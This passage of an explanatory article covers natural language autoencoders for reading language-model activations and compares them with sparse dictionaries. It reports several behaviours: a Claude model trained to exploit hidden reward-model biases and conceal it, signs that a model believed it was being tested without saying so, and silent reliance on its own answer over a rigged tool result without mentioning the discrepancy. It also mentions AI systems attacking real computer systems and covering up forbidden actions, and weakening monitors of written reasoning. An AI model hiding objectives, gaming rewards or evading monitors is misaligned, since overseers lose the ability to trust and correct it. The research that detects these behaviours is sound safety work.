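Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the outcome. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

### From activations to text and back

Neurons and dictionaries both describe an activation as a combination of items from a fixed list. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic instead trained language models to describe an activation in ordinary sentences.

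A natural language autoencoder has the same outline as a sparse one, with text in the middle instead of feature strengths. It consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives a prompt that asks for an explanation of a vector. The activation x takes the place of one token's vector in that prompt, and the verbalizer writes a text z of a few short paragraphs.
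2. The reconstructor reads z without seeing x. It has only the layers up to the one that x came from, and a final linear step turns its last activation into an estimate x̂.

Training minimizes the average of ‖x − x̂‖². The reconstructor can learn this by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, because choosing a word is a discrete step that blocks the usual calculation of how each weight affects the error. It samples several explanations, and training makes those with a smaller error more likely.

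At first, the verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never seen an activation in its input, so the researchers first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. After this stage, the explained variance was 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. These figures can't be compared directly with those for Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries, because they come from different models and the team scaled every activation to length one.

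The loss does not require the explanation to be true or even readable, so the two models could end up using a private code. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased explanations, shuffled their parts or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. Explained variance fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

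The team trained autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. On tasks where they knew what an activation should contain, the explanations became more informative as training continued, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification task, the score for Opus rose from 83% to 86%. The Opus autoencoder had the lowest explained variance of the three throughout training, yet did best on four of the five tasks. The researchers caution that this is not a controlled comparison of model sizes, but it is another case in which reconstruction quality poorly predicts what a reader can learn.

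### False details and useful themes

The explanations contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source that the text did not mention. The rate of such errors stayed roughly constant during training. Statements about the general theme were true more often than specific ones. Statements that appeared at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true than those that appeared once.

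The researchers therefore use the explanations mainly to form hypotheses, which they check in other ways. For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, Russian appeared in the explanations well before the model wrote any, and before the prompt contained any plausible hint of it. The team suspected that some training examples had a prompt translated into English but an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

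In another case, Opus used a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The text explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. The researchers checked this with dictionary features and found that features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem, which is evidence for the mechanism the explanations had suggested.

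Editing an explanation can also change behaviour. The researchers told Opus in its instructions that even numbers earn a reward, then asked for an odd number, and it usually gave an even one. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation, reconstructed a vector from each version, and steered the model along the difference between the two. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it did not simply promote the words of the new answer. But the underlying behaviour was fragile, and they could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

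The method was most useful for finding thoughts that a model does not write down. Across 16 standard tests of Opus 4.6, the researchers read explanations at 50 random tokens of each response and looked for signs that the model believed it was being tested. In 10 of the tests, more than 5% of responses showed such signs, and in seven of those 10, the model did not openly state this belief in any response. Two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work also showed the signs, and both were conversations about designing tests. The researchers cannot observe what the model actually believes, so they treat these rates as relative measures.

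### An audit with both tools

One experiment compares the new method with dictionaries on discovery, the task that defenders of dictionaries say matters most. The researchers used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to misbehave. Its training text included invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this.

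An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated this model with different sets of tools. It succeeded if it found the root cause, which was that the model knew of these biases and was exploiting them. The researchers trained the dictionary and the natural language autoencoder on the same layer, using general text that did not include the invented documents.

With the natural language autoencoder, agents could find the root cause without access to the model's training data. They typically provoked an odd behaviour, such as putting chocolate in an omelette, and then found an explanation that described it as a known reward-model bias. Dictionaries did not reliably help in any version of the experiment. They revealed features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

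This result fits the earlier evidence on concept frequency. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which agents succeeded only when the dictionary's training text included the invented documents, although the model had learned the concept in both cases. Even in a production-scale model, then, whether a dictionary reveals a concept can depend on how often the concept appears in the dictionary's own training text.

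The comparison was not entirely even because the verbalizer started as a copy of the misbehaving model. Its weights already contained knowledge of the invented documents, which some explanations named, and it might have added that knowledge itself instead of reading it from the activation. A dictionary applies one matrix and a threshold, so it has much less capacity to add information that isn't in the activation. The choice of layer also mattered, since an autoencoder trained on activations from two thirds of the way through the model revealed specific biases but not the idea behind them. When agents could search only the text containing the invented documents, plain search worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

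Compute also limits the method. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token is impractical beyond roughly ten thousand tokens. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 specialized processors. A dictionary needs far less compute to process large amounts of text.

In this form, the method also cannot be used on both small and large models. It requires the model under study to write a coherent explanation, which a one-layer transformer could hardly do. A dictionary works the same way on 512 neurons as on the residual stream of Claude, so it is better suited to comparing small models with large ones, whatever its shortcomings as an auditing tool.

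### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic continued to work on dictionaries after May 2026, and in June it described research on "turn-averaged" sparse autoencoders. It was also developing ways to read a model without a dictionary. One is the Jacobian lens, which estimates how changes in an activation affect what comes later, averages the estimates over many positions in text, and uses the result to read out the concepts that a layer represents. In October, Anthropic published a version that groups similar activations first and discards groups with poor readings, which revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

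Lindsey (2026) announced a broader change in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3, 2026. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and research that describes a model's thinking at other levels of detail.

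Methods that inspect activations are more urgent partly because reading a model's written reasoning may become a less effective way to monitor it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The team needs to investigate incidents. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and explaining such cases often depends on knowing what the model was thinking when it acted. The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour in new situations, because attempts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts.

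The change also reflects which methods have worked. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has been easier. Anthropic already builds monitors on such translations and runs them on its production models, although Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.
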